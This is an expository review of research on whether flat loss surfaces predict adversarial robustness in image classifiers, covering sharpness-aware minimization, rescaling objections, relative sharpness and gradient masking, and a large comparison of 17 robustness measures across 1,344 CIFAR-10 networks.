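Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 to improve ordinary accuracy, looks for flat minima without using adversarial examples. Each update computes the gradient on clean images, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, and computes a second gradient there. It then applies the second gradient to the original weights.

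Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, reported that SAM also made networks more robust. The same researchers and three others extended the tests in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024). These are their results for a ResNet-18 with ρ = 0.4, under AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit of 32/255:

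| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy, but models trained with it were still far less robust than adversarially trained ones. The attacks were also weaker than usual. They were limited to a Euclidean length of 32/255, or 0.125, while the usual limit of 8/255 on each pixel value allows perturbations up to 14 times as long. The results don't show that SAM would help against these larger perturbations.

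To explain the improvement, Zhang and colleagues analysed a linear classifier on artificial data. One feature usually matches the label, and a small perturbation can't reverse that feature. Many weaker features each lean towards the label by a small amount η, so an attacker can cancel much of their signal. The classifier becomes more robust as it puts more weight on the strong feature relative to the weak ones.

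Adversarial training with limit ε multiplies this relative weight by η/(η − ε), and SAM with a small weight change of size ε multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the relative weight, while SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. The theory explains the direction of SAM's effect, but the effect is tiny in this example.

More recently, in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) applied sharpness-aware training to networks from which they had removed 80–90% of the weights, adjusting SAM's ρ to the share removed. These networks coped better with common corruptions, such as noise and blur, than the other pruned networks tested. That is weak evidence about robustness to attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SAM with ρ = 0.3 was slightly less accurate than ordinary training (32.6% against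 34.9%), although it was clearly more robust to attacks.

### Why successful training doesn't make flatness a good predictor

AWP and SAM change more than flatness, and networks with similarly flat loss surfaces can differ considerably in robustness. Wu, Xia and Wang replaced AWP's worst-case weight changes with random ones, which had to be about 200 times as large to produce a similarly flat surface. Changes of that size made the network hard to train, and its robust accuracy fell.

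Increasing the strength of AWP eventually had a similar result. When the weight changes were allowed to reach 2% of the norm of each layer's weights, the surface was the flattest and the robust generalization gap the smallest, but robust accuracy was lower on both training and test images. Of the training methods Wu, Xia and Wang compared, early stopping gave the flattest surface but not the highest robust accuracy. They concluded that flatness reduces the gap, but that this raises test robustness only if the network is also robust on its training images.

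Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied ordinary generalization in two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that in some settings the flattest networks generalize. In others, some of the flattest networks generalize poorly, yet algorithms that minimise sharpness still find ones that generalize well. Flatness alone therefore can't explain why the algorithms succeed in those settings.

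### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make it almost arbitrarily sharp without changing what it computes. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. If the weights in one layer become 10 times as large and those in the next layer a tenth as large, the two changes cancel.

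Take a network with one weight per layer, f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), and train it to output 1 when x = 1, with the loss ½(f(1) − 1)². Both of these settings fit perfectly and give the same output for every x:

| w₁ | w₂ | Curvature along w₁ | Curvature along w₂ | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |

In larger networks too, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 divides its block of the Hessian by 100, and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 multiplies its block by 100. A larger factor can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, and the trace grows with it, but clean accuracy, robust accuracy and every adversarial example stay the same.

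Defining flatness by the size of the flat region instead of by curvature doesn't solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues proved that in these networks, the region of nearly constant loss around any minimum has infinite volume, so all minima are equally flat by that definition.

Training methods produce weights of different sizes, so a flatness measure that depends on weight size may reflect that size instead of robustness, even if nobody deliberately rescales networks in practice. Stutz and colleagues doubled the weights of an adversarially trained network in a way that left its robustness unchanged, and the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian fell from 1,990 to 505. Halving the weights raised it to 7,936. Across their models, the largest eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness.

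### Scale-invariant measures

The remedy is to scale each weight change to the size of the weights. In the example above, a 1% change to w₁ is 0.01 in one network and 0.1 in the other. The loss rises by 0.00005 in both networks, since ½ × 1 × 0.01² = ½ × 0.01 × 0.1². AWP and the scores of Stutz and colleagues scale the change to each layer's weights. Relative sharpness achieves the same invariance by multiplying the trace of a layer's Hessian by the squared norm of its weights. Adaptive sharpness, from Kwon and colleagues, scales the permitted change to the size of each individual weight.

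Even with these adjustments, rescaling the logits can change the measured sharpness. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out that once a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying its weights by ever larger factors drives its adaptive sharpness to zero. Dividing each image's logits by their standard deviation across classes before computing the loss prevents this. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness with and without this correction.

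They asked whether it could predict ordinary test error, so their results bear on the original reason for trusting flatness, not on attacks. They compared only models with the same architecture and training data, which should have made the task easier:

- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative.
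- For 72 versions of a CLIP model, all but one of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness did not identify the most accurate ones. On sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs, sharper models did better.
- For 50 versions of the language model BERT, the correlation was never above 0.04, even on a test where their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

To check whether transformers or large datasets were to blame, Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had lower test error. But across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they corrected for the scale of the logits. Higher learning rates gave flatter networks, but a higher learning rate helps in some settings and hurts in others.

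There may be no universally correct definition of sharpness. In a simple model that can be analysed exactly, adaptive average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the worst-case version equals the largest absolute value. A low sum is a good sign if only a few inputs matter, while a low maximum is a better sign if many inputs each matter a little, so choosing the right measure would require knowing something about the data in advance.

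*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) found that SAM, weight decay and data augmentation often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better generalization and robustness. By contrast, Stutz and colleagues found that weight decay and data augmentation made the robust loss flatter. Whether flatter minima are more or less robust may therefore depend on which loss one measures, as well as on the models.

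The amount of training data matters too. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) presents evidence that training on a large dataset leads to minima that look sharp when the loss is measured on a smaller one. In its high-dimensional experiments, no flat minimum performed as well as these sharp ones. If this carries over to adversarial training, ranking models by flatness could undervalue those trained on the most data, which currently include the most robust ones. The one relevant comparison in Stutz and colleagues' table points the other way, because the network trained with extra unlabelled images was the most robust of the 19 and had the second-lowest average-case score.

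## How can a model have a flat loss surface and still be easy to fool?

A classifier can have a flat loss surface and still be easy to fool because the surface flattens wherever the classifier is very confident, whether its answer is right or wrong. Raising the classifier's confidence can therefore flatten the surface without moving the decision boundary. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (ICLR 2026), Walter, Adilova and colleagues conclude that flatness limits how much the loss changes close to an input but doesn't make the classifier robust farther away.

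### Weight size, confidence and feature size

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) proposed relative flatness to avoid the rescaling problem in ReLU networks. Walter and colleagues use relative sharpness, a simplified single-layer version in which low values mean a flat surface.

They split the classifier into two parts. A feature extractor φ turns the image into a list of numbers called features, of which a standard ResNet-18 has 512. The last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix w to get the logits, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With the cross-entropy loss, the relative sharpness of the last layer for one image is

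κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · Σᵢ φᵢ²

where ŷⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and φᵢ is the i-th feature. The three factors are:

- the size of the weights, as the sum of their squares
- the model's uncertainty, which for two classes is 0.5 when both have a probability of 0.5, and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 0.99
- the size of the features, again as a sum of squares

Computing κ takes one forward pass per image, which is far less compute than an attack needs. But the formula doesn't include the correct label, so with the same weights and feature size, a probability of 0.99 gives the same κ whether it is assigned to the right class or the wrong one.

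The simplified measure also brings back part of the rescaling problem. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing every last-layer weight by 10 leaves κ unchanged, as intended, but rescaling only one feature and its weight this way changes κ. With features (1, 1) and weights (1, 1), the product of the two size factors is 2 × 2 = 4. Features (10, 1) and weights (0.1, 1) give the same logit, but the product is 101 × 1.01, or about 102. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same team, acknowledges this in a footnote.

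Walter and colleagues measure only the last layer because ReLU, linear and convolutional layers add no curvature of their own. If the Hessian is zero at the output, it is zero in every earlier layer. This doesn't hold for transformers, whose attention layers can add curvature. An earlier layer can still be sharper than the last, contrary to Walter and colleagues' claim. In their plots for a WideResNet-28-4, sharpness reaches about 40 in the last layer and about 1,500 four layers earlier, although it rises and falls in the same way in both.

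### Flattening a network without changing its predictions

Suppose that a last layer has the weights (1, 0) for one class and (−1, 0) for the other, and that an image has the features (1, 0). The logits are 1 and −1, so the margin between them is 2. Multiplying all the last-layer weights by 5 has these effects:

| | Original | Weights × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1 and −1 | 5 and −5 |
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.881 | 0.99995 |
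| Weight factor | 2 | 50 |
| Uncertainty factor | 0.210 | 0.000091 |
| κ | 0.42 | 0.0045 |

The weight factor grows 25-fold, but the uncertainty factor shrinks about 2,300-fold, so κ falls about 92-fold. Yet no predicted label changes on any input, so the nearest misclassified input is as far away as before. If the last layer has a bias term, it must also be multiplied by 5. These results follow from the formula and don't require an experiment.

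Scaling can also raise κ. If the margin is 0.2 instead of 2, multiplying the weights by 5 makes κ about 20 times as large. With two classes, κ rises as the weights grow until the scaled margin reaches about 2.4, then falls. Moderate scaling can therefore flatten the surface at confident predictions and sharpen it near the boundary. A large enough factor brings κ close to zero for any input that isn't exactly on the boundary.

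Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, had already made a related point about ordinary generalization. Under the cross-entropy loss, networks with a low loss and large weights tend to look flat on Hessian-based measures. L2 regularization penalises large weights, so it should give sharper networks even when it helps them generalize. Granziol confirmed this on MNIST and CIFAR-100. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) notes that the last-layer measure can change substantially with confidence or scaling while the classifier stays the same. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives relative flatness for convolutional layers and finds a form consistent with this link between flatness and confidence.

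### From a changed image to changed weights

Walter and colleagues connect κ to adversarial examples in three steps:

1. Changing the image by a distance of at most δ changes its features by at most Lδ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor. If the feature vector has a length of at least r, the relative change Δ is at most Lδ/r.
2. The changed features give the same logits as the original features would if the last layer's weights had changed by the same relative amount, Δ.
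3. κ limits how much the curvature of the loss can add to the loss when the weights change by that amount.

The second step exchanges input changes and weight changes, as in the first layer of a fully connected network. This also works in the last layer of a typical convolutional network, because that layer is fully connected.

For a network at a minimum of the loss, and images rescaled to a length of at most 1, the result is

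loss increase ≤ (L²δ²/2r²) · κ + (L⁶δ³/24r³) · km

where k is the number of classes and m is the number of features. The guaranteed radius is the largest δ that keeps the right-hand side within a chosen tolerance ε. Lowering κ increases this radius, but only until the second term dominates, because that term doesn't contain κ. At κ = 0, the radius is

δ = (r/L²) · (24ε/km)^(1/3)

With ten classes, 512 features, r = 1 and ε = 1, this is 0.17 if L is 1 and 0.0017 if L is 10. Flattening the loss surface further cannot increase either value.

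Flatness doesn't limit L, because the formula for κ uses the features of the image itself, not how quickly they change nearby. In the two-class example, the features have to move a distance of 1 to reach the decision boundary. If L is 1, the image has to move at least as far, but if L is 100, a change of 0.01 might be enough, even though κ is 0.42 in both cases. A full guarantee therefore needs a bound on L, but Walter and colleagues note that global Lipschitz constants are usually too coarse to be useful and local ones take too much computation to estimate accurately.

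The guarantee also covers only the loss, so it doesn't always rule out a changed label. Walter and colleagues call a model robust at an input if no perturbation of length δ or less raises the loss by more than ε. They point out that an increase of more than log k, where k is the number of classes, always means a changed label. With ten classes, log k is about 2.3, but the label can change once the loss exceeds about 0.69. Ruling out an increase of more than 2.3 therefore doesn't rule out an adversarial example.

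### Errors in the bound

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that the bound can fail because it leaves out the slope of the loss. Walter and colleagues drop the slope because they take it to be zero at a minimum. But training minimises the average loss over a dataset, and at that minimum the slopes for individual examples can cancel out without any of them being zero.

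Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, 1. Two are labelled 1 and one is labelled 0, so the best possible classifier gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023. The bound allows an increase of only 0.000011, about 1/210 of that.

The slope matters in trained networks too. Opazo tested five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 by moving the features of 2,048 test images in the direction that raised each image's loss fastest. For every model and image, changes of up to 0.3% of the feature length raised the loss by more than the κ term allowed. With a tolerance of 0.10, the radius calculated from κ alone was too large in 24% of cases. These tests changed the features directly, so they don't show how often an attacker who can only change pixels would break the guarantee.

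A separate problem is that the bound's second term leaves out the size of the weights. A relative change of Δ moves the weights by a distance of Δ‖w‖, so the loss can rise much further when the weights are large. Suppose the features are the two numbers in the input, and the last layer has the weights (100, 0) and (−100, 0). Moving an input from (0.1, 0.9) to (−0.1, 0.9) changes the label and raises the loss from almost zero to 20. With L = 1 and r = 0.9, κ is less than 0.0001 and the bound allows an increase of about 0.002. Adding the slope term back to the bound wouldn't help, because the slope at the starting point is close to zero.

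The radius at κ = 0 is not a reliable guarantee, because scaling the last layer can bring κ arbitrarily close to zero even for a classifier with an adversarial example well inside that radius.

Opazo offers a replacement that avoids both problems:

loss increase ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖d‖ + (D²/8) · ‖d‖²

Here d is the change in the features, g is the slope of the loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the weights of any two classes. The bound held in all of Opazo's tests on trained networks. It was nearly exact for tiny changes, but for changes of 1% of the feature length it was typically 38 times the actual increase. The bound also requires a value for L before it can guarantee anything about changes to the image.

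Opazo found another way to change κ without changing the classifier. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all of an image's logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but it changes ‖w‖² and therefore κ. One standard way of writing a softmax classifier sets one class's weights to zero, which on average makes κ twice as large as when the weights sum to zero across classes.

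Subtracting the average weight vector before computing κ solves this problem but doesn't remove the effect of confidence. In the two-class example, the weights already average to zero, and κ still falls 92-fold.

### Scaling trained networks

Walter and colleagues tested their theory by multiplying the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50. They used a ResNet-18, a WideResNet-28-4, a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-11, each with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. The attack was deliberately weak, with 25 PGD steps and perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 0.025. It left the ResNet-18 with 90.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

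Larger factors made the loss rise less along the path of the attack, as the theory predicts. In the example Walter and colleagues plot, the loss rose steadily from the start with a factor of 0.5. With a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant for many steps and then rose sharply. They call the regions of nearly constant loss "basins".

The two-class example shows why the basins end so abruptly. These are the losses as an attack lowers the original margin from 2 to −1, with the label changing at 0:

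| Margin before scaling | Loss, factor 1 | Loss, factor 5 | Loss, factor 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.00005 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.007 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 5.01 | 50.00 |

Scaling the network flattens the loss on the correctly classified side of the boundary and makes it much steeper on the other side, without moving the boundary. If the tolerance is a loss increase of 0.3, an attacker has to lower the margin to 0.63 in the original network and to 0.21 in the network scaled by 5. The scaled network is therefore more robust by the loss-based definition, although both networks have the same adversarial examples.

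Comparisons between images within a single network better support Walter and colleagues' claim that flatness goes with a more stable loss nearby. Without any scaling, images with a lower κ tended to have wider basins. All these images share the same last-layer weights, so rescaling those weights cannot explain the pattern. This suggests that κ could help find the images on which a given model is most vulnerable, which is a different task from ranking models. The relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100, and the basins were too narrow to prevent label changes under ordinary attacks.

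### Confident mistakes in flat regions

Walter and colleagues also measured κ at every step of a stronger attack, with ten PGD steps at the usual limit of 8/255. Sharpness rose for a few steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising until it levelled off. The formula explains this pattern because its uncertainty factor is largest near the decision boundary, where the model is least certain. As the attack continues, the model becomes confident again, but in the wrong label, so the factor shrinks.

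The team calls these flat regions of confident mistakes the "uncanny valley" and found them in all four architectures. On CIFAR-100, the images were already in fairly sharp regions before the attack, but they still ended up in flat ones.

Low sharpness can be a sign that an image is adversarial. In a preliminary test on a WideResNet-28-4, a simple threshold on κ distinguished clean images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy. An attacker who knew about the threshold could presumably evade it by stopping the attack earlier, before the model became so confident.

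In 2024, Walter and colleagues examined networks adversarially trained with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255, then subjected them to stronger attacks. Sharpness peaked later in networks trained with higher limits, and those trained with limits above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions. Adversarial prompts for three language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, rarely reached a truly flat region. The researchers suspect this is because attacks on text are weaker.

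A comparison in the later preprint is a particular problem for ranking models by flatness. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained at 8/255 had much wider basins than an ordinary one, so wide that Walter and colleagues used an attack with 20 times the radius to study them. Yet the more robust network was also sharper, with a last-layer Hessian trace of about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. Walter and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

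### How flatness can block the attack used to measure robustness

Scaling the last layer can also make a fragile network pass a PGD test. Walter and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 with ten PGD steps at 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 0%. When they multiplied its last-layer weights by 100, robust accuracy on the same test rose to 93%, equal to the network's clean accuracy. Between these extremes, lower sharpness went with higher measured robustness, so anyone relying on this attack alone would have concluded that flatness was an excellent predictor of robustness.

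The scaled network was no more robust. Adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the scaled versions every time. Walter and colleagues call the result gradient masking and attribute PGD's failure to a lack of curvature. That can't be the full explanation, because PGD works very well on a loss that slopes evenly. PGD fails on the scaled network because the slope disappears along with the curvature. Dividing the logits by 100 before the attack, Croce and Hein's remedy for this kind of masking, would bring the measured robust accuracy back to 0%.

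## How did the measures fare when compared on the same 1,344 models?

None of the 17 measures that Kim and colleagues compared on 1,344 networks predicted robustness reliably, and the ones that came closest required running an attack on the network. Parameter count was nearly useless. The results also depend on whether the target is robust accuracy or the robust generalization gap. By one measure of flatness, networks with sharper loss surfaces had smaller gaps but also lower robust accuracy.

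### The networks and the measures

Kim and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and varied eight choices:

- architecture: ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10 or WideResNet-34-10
- training method: ordinary training, plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART
- attack steps per training image: 1 or 10
- optimizer: standard gradient descent, with or without AWP
- batch size, the number of images per update: 32, 64, 128 or 256
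- data augmentation: none, or random cropping and mirroring
- extra training images: with or without
- early stopping: with or without

All combinations would give 1,536 networks, but ordinary training has no attack steps to vary, so its networks presumably count once instead of twice. That leaves 1,152 adversarially trained networks and 192 ordinary ones, which matches the total of 1,344.

The team attacked every network with ten PGD steps at 8/255, on both training and test images. They computed the measures on the training images only, following earlier work on generalization, which tries to infer performance on new data from the data used in training. The measures belong to five families:

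- Weight norms describe the size of the weights. This family includes parameter count and the path norm, which one obtains by squaring every weight, feeding in an image of all ones and adding up the outputs.
- Margins describe how clearly the correct class wins. The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of its nearest rival. The average loss and boundary thickness also belong here.
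- Smoothness measures, such as the local Lipschitz constant, describe how much the output changes between an image and its attacked version.
- Flatness measures include estimated sharpness, the rise in loss after one step in the weight direction that raises it fastest. They also include average flatness, the average-case score from Stutz and colleagues. High values of both mean a sharp surface, despite the second one's name.
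- Gradient norms describe how steep the loss is. The input-gradient norm is the length of the gradient with respect to the image, averaged over images.

For eight of the measures, Kim and colleagues also computed a second version on training images that PGD had altered.

### Simpson's paradox and two ways of averaging

The simplest summary is Kendall's τ over all 1,344 networks, which compares about 900,000 pairs. This total τ can mislead because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when one combines the groups. Here is an invented example with six networks:

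| Training method | Batch size | Measure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 1 | 40 |
| A | 64 | 2 | 45 |
| A | 128 | 3 | 50 |
| B | 32 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 64 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 128 | 6 | 20 |

Within each training method, networks with a higher measure always have a larger gap, so τ is 1. Across all six networks, the 6 pairs that share a method follow that order and the 9 mixed pairs reverse it, so τ is (6 − 9) / 15, or −0.2. The measure is therefore reliable only for comparing networks trained with the same method.

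Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a trend that reversed when they pooled networks of different depths. They studied about 150 networks from a competition to predict ordinary test accuracy. One of their measures was based on the spectral norm of each layer, which is the most that the layer's weights can stretch an input. In one of the competition's two tasks, more accurate networks tended to have larger norms than other networks of the same depth, but smaller norms across all depths.

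One response is to vary a single choice at a time. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) introduced an average called ψ for its comparison of more than 10,000 ordinarily trained networks. For batch size, ψ is the average of the τ values calculated within each group of networks that differ only in batch size. In the table above, ψ is 1 for batch size and −1 for training method.

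Jiang and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a hypothetical measure that depends only on a network's depth and ranks networks of equal depth at random. On their collection, it would have a respectable total τ of 0.362, but its ψ, averaged over all the training choices, would be only 0.11.

Kim and colleagues added a second average, π, which fixes one choice and lets all the others vary. To compute π for training method, they ranked the networks trained with each method separately, such as all those trained with TRADES, and averaged the four values of τ. In the six-network table, fixing the method is the same as varying the batch size, because those are the only two choices. With eight choices, the two averages differ, because π for training method is computed from rankings of hundreds of networks and ψ from comparisons of four at a time.

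They preferred π because the values behind ψ varied widely, which they attributed to the strong effect of training settings on the gap. For the number of attack steps, some of this variation is unavoidable. There are only two options, so each comparison involves two networks and τ can only be 1 or −1. If the average is near zero, the standard deviation has to be near 1, however good or bad the measure is.

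The second average showed a relationship that pooling had weakened. One weight norm, the logarithm of the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of each layer's sum of squared weights), has a total τ of 0.18 with the gap. With the architecture fixed, τ rises to 0.37 and is almost the same for all three architectures. The norm ranges from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from about 140 to 200 for WideResNet-28-10, so a comparison between the two mostly reflects architecture.

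### Predicting the gap and predicting robust accuracy

The main results in the study concern the robust generalization gap. Results for robust accuracy on the test set are in an appendix, and citations of the study easily blur the two. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, for example, cite it for the lack of a universal indicator of "robust generalization capability", which could mean either one. These are the values of total τ:

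| Measure | Requires an attack | τ with the gap | τ with robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | No | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Estimated sharpness | No | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Input-gradient norm | No | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Boundary thickness | Yes | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Average flatness | Yes | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Probability margin on PGD examples | Yes | 0.79 | 0.60 |

A large gap is bad and a high robust accuracy is good, so the same sign means opposite things in the two columns. For average flatness, sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps (−0.36), which seems to contradict the case for flat surfaces. But they also tended to have lower robust accuracy (−0.42), which agrees with what Stutz and colleagues found. Similarly, networks with a larger input-gradient norm had smaller gaps but were slightly less robust.

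Boundary thickness had almost no relationship with the gap, although models with thicker boundaries tended to have higher robust accuracy. Estimated sharpness was weakly related to robust accuracy, but sharper networks were unexpectedly a little more robust.

Parameter count had a correlation (τ) close to zero with both targets, but this was a weak test of size. With only three architectures, about a third of all model pairs had the same parameter count, so τ couldn't have exceeded about 0.67 even if size had perfectly predicted the order of every other pair. When only the architecture varied, the average τ with robust accuracy was 0.14, a slight advantage for larger networks.

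If there are no ties, a measure with a τ of 0.60 orders 80% of pairs correctly, and one with a τ of 0.32 orders 66% correctly. A τ of 0.32 is not much better than a very crude score would achieve. If all 192 ordinary networks were less robust than the rest, a score that only separated them from the other models and ordered each group at random would have a τ of about 0.25.

All the measures with a τ of about 0.6 for robust accuracy use PGD examples. They also take more computation than the robust accuracy test they would replace, because Kim and colleagues computed them on at least 50,000 training images, while the test runs the same attack on only 10,000 test images.

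Among the measures that don't require an attack, the inverse margin did best, with a τ of 0.44. It equals 1/γ², where γ is the probability margin that 90% of clean training images exceed. Networks that were less sure of their hardest training images therefore tended to be more robust. The correlation remained when the training method was fixed, with an average τ of 0.47. But the inverse margin was nearly useless for predicting the gap, with a τ of 0.07.

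### Small gaps in networks that are not robust

A network that fails on every attacked image has no gap between training and test robust accuracy, because both are 0%. Many networks in the collection are not robust, including the 192 ordinary ones. Half of the adversarially trained networks used only one attack step per image, which can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network withstands single-step attacks but loses its robustness to PGD.

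These three invented networks show what this does to the correlation with boundary thickness:

| Network | Thickness | Training robust accuracy | Test robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Adversarially trained, overfitted | 0.8 | 95% | 45% | 50 |
| Adversarially trained, stopped early | 1.4 | 65% | 52% | 13 |

Of the two robust networks, the one with the thicker boundary has the smaller gap, so τ is −1. Adding the ordinary network raises τ to 0.33, because that network has both the thinnest boundary and the smallest gap. All three networks are in the expected order when ranked by robust accuracy.

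Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis for networks with an average loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images (random guessing gives about 2.3). The restriction changed several correlations with the gap considerably:

| Measure | All networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Estimated sharpness | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| Average flatness | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 |
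| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Probability margin on PGD examples | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Boundary thickness improved the most. Yang and colleagues, who proposed it, had compared only networks with plain adversarial training. When Kim and colleagues looked only at networks of that kind in their own collection, they also found a correlation, which they call strong. But the correlation averaged −0.17 across the four training methods, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the value for plain adversarial training can't be stronger than about −0.44.

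Among the robust networks, the average τ with the training method fixed was −0.61, and it barely differed between methods. So the fragile networks had probably hidden the relationship more than any difference between plain adversarial training and TRADES or MART had. However, thickness may add little information beyond the loss under attack. When the team compared only networks whose losses on attacked training images were within 0.1 of each other, the average τ was 0.06.

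Another flatness measure did worse once the fragile networks were gone. It takes the largest random weight change that raises the error rate by less than 10 points and uses the inverse of its size. Computed on PGD examples, it had a τ of 0.59 with the gap across all networks and 0.26 among the robust ones. A fragile network already gets almost every attacked image wrong, so changing its weights can hardly raise its error rate, and it looks extremely flat. The measure was mostly separating robust networks from fragile ones. (The study describes high values of this measure as flat, but according to its own formula they mean sharp.)

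In the restricted analysis, networks that were flatter by estimated sharpness had larger gaps when trained without early stopping, the opposite of the usual expectation. With early stopping, there was almost no relationship. Confidence may explain this. Overfitted networks are highly confident on their training images, and Walter and colleagues showed that the loss surface flattens where a network is confident.

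### Margin and the fit to the training data

The probability margin on PGD examples is the best single predictor of the gap. Networks that classified attacked training images more decisively had larger gaps, even though adversarial training aims to increase this margin. Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization. The networks with the highest robust accuracy on test images had losses between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images, well above the lowest losses in the collection.

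This correlation is strong largely because of how the gap is defined. The margin on attacked training images is closely related to robust accuracy on those images, which is one of the gap's two terms. Robust accuracy also had a wider range on the training images than on the test images.

A formula that the team fitted to the robust networks shows the same thing:

predicted gap = 57.32 − 514.11 × (input-gradient norm) − 23.87 × (loss on PGD examples)

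If a network fits every attacked training image perfectly, its loss and gradient are both close to zero, and the formula predicts a gap of about 57 points. Robust accuracy would then be 100% on training images and about 43% on test images. The formula's predictions correlate with the actual gap at τ = 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the loss alone.

Robust accuracy was much harder to predict than the gap. Formulas combining the loss on PGD examples with one other measure explained 86% to 91% of the gap's variation across networks, but similar formulas fitted to robust accuracy explained only 4% to 48%. Adding a measure to such a fit can't make it worse, so the loss on PGD examples by itself explains at most about 4% of the variation in robust accuracy.

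A straight line would miss the peak between 0.5 and 1.0, so the loss may be somewhat more informative than this result suggests. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the loss's τ of −0.58 for robust accuracy across all networks. Much of that correlation probably comes from separating robust networks from fragile ones, which is the easy part of the task.

### How to read the input-gradient result

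The input-gradient norm is the most interesting of the attack-free measures because its relationship with the gap persisted under every condition the team tried. Among networks with similar losses on PGD examples, its average τ was −0.35, the strongest of all the measures. Networks with larger input gradients therefore tended to have smaller gaps, and Kim and colleagues point out that smaller gradients are not simply better.

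Other evidence links small gradients to robustness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robust models have clearly smaller gradients on unaltered images than non-robust models do. Penalising large gradients during training, without generating any adversarial examples, gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness on ImageNet. A gradient penalty also worked well in experiments by Srinivas and colleagues.

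These findings are compatible because a gradient can be small for two reasons. The network's output may change slowly around the image, which makes the network hard to attack. Or the network may give the correct answer a probability so close to 1 that the loss is near zero and has almost no slope. Overfitting produces this second kind of small gradient on training images, where Kim and colleagues measured gradients. Srinivas and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images, which fits this explanation.

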